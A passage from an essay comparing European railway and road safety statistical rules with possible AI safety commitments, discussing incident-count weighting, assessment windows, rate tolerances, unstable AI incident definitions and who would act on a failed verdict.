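The weighting can also produce absurd verdicts on incident counts. With 19, 20 or 21 incidents in year 8, the developer would have failed the second step because its weighted average would have been above 9.6, but with any number from 22 to 33 it would have passed. At 33 incidents, the plain average is 12.6 and the weighted average is just under 9.6. On a railway, such a high yearly total usually comes from one crash with many victims, but for an AI developer it would mean 33 separate serious incidents, which are strong evidence that something has changed.

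### What would work for AI

Several parts of these rules would suit AI commitments. Both set the statistic, the window and the limit in advance, so a developer could not choose between a single year and an average afterwards. An outside body does the calculation. The railway rule measures harm and the number of accidents separately, and the road rule measures counts and rates separately, which makes it harder to miss one getting worse while the other improves. The check for repeated failure is also useful where false alarms have serious consequences, though for severe incidents one failure should be enough to start an investigation.

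Measures of AI safety should not adopt the railway weighting or the removal of the worst accident. Both limit how much an extreme event affects the estimate of the underlying rate. That is defensible for railways, where a century of experience has shown what a crash can do. With AI, the worst incident is the one evaluators most need to examine, because it may be the first sign of a new ability or a new way to fail.

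Other features of these rules wouldn't work for AI because it lacks the data they depend on. Railway companies have to report how far their trains travel, and the railway rule's 20% tolerance makes sense only because that distance is known much more precisely than that. Even for autonomous vehicles, the 2025 US crash rate was about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, depending on the mileage estimate. If the limit were 5, the first rate would meet it and the second would exceed it, with or without a 20% tolerance. AI developers know their own usage, so they could make a rate target workable by publishing it, but an outside body would have to check the figures.

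AI also lacks stable definitions. EU law defines a significant railway accident as one that causes a death or serious injury, at least €150,000 of damage, or the suspension of trains on a main line for six hours or more. Even with definitions this concrete and more than 15 years of work on data quality, a change of data source distorted the results for one group of victims. AI incident reports have no agreed counting rules yet, so a five-year average would mix several definitions. A reference value based on the first few years would be out of date before it was complete.

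The railway rule uses a six-year reference period and a five-year assessment window, while the median leading AI model keeps its lead for about seven weeks. An AI version would need a shorter window and a limit that does not depend on a long history, which would mean more false alarms. It would also need someone with the duty to act on a bad verdict. ERA's rule flagged 31 cases in six years, and the agency could find an explanation for little more than half of them.
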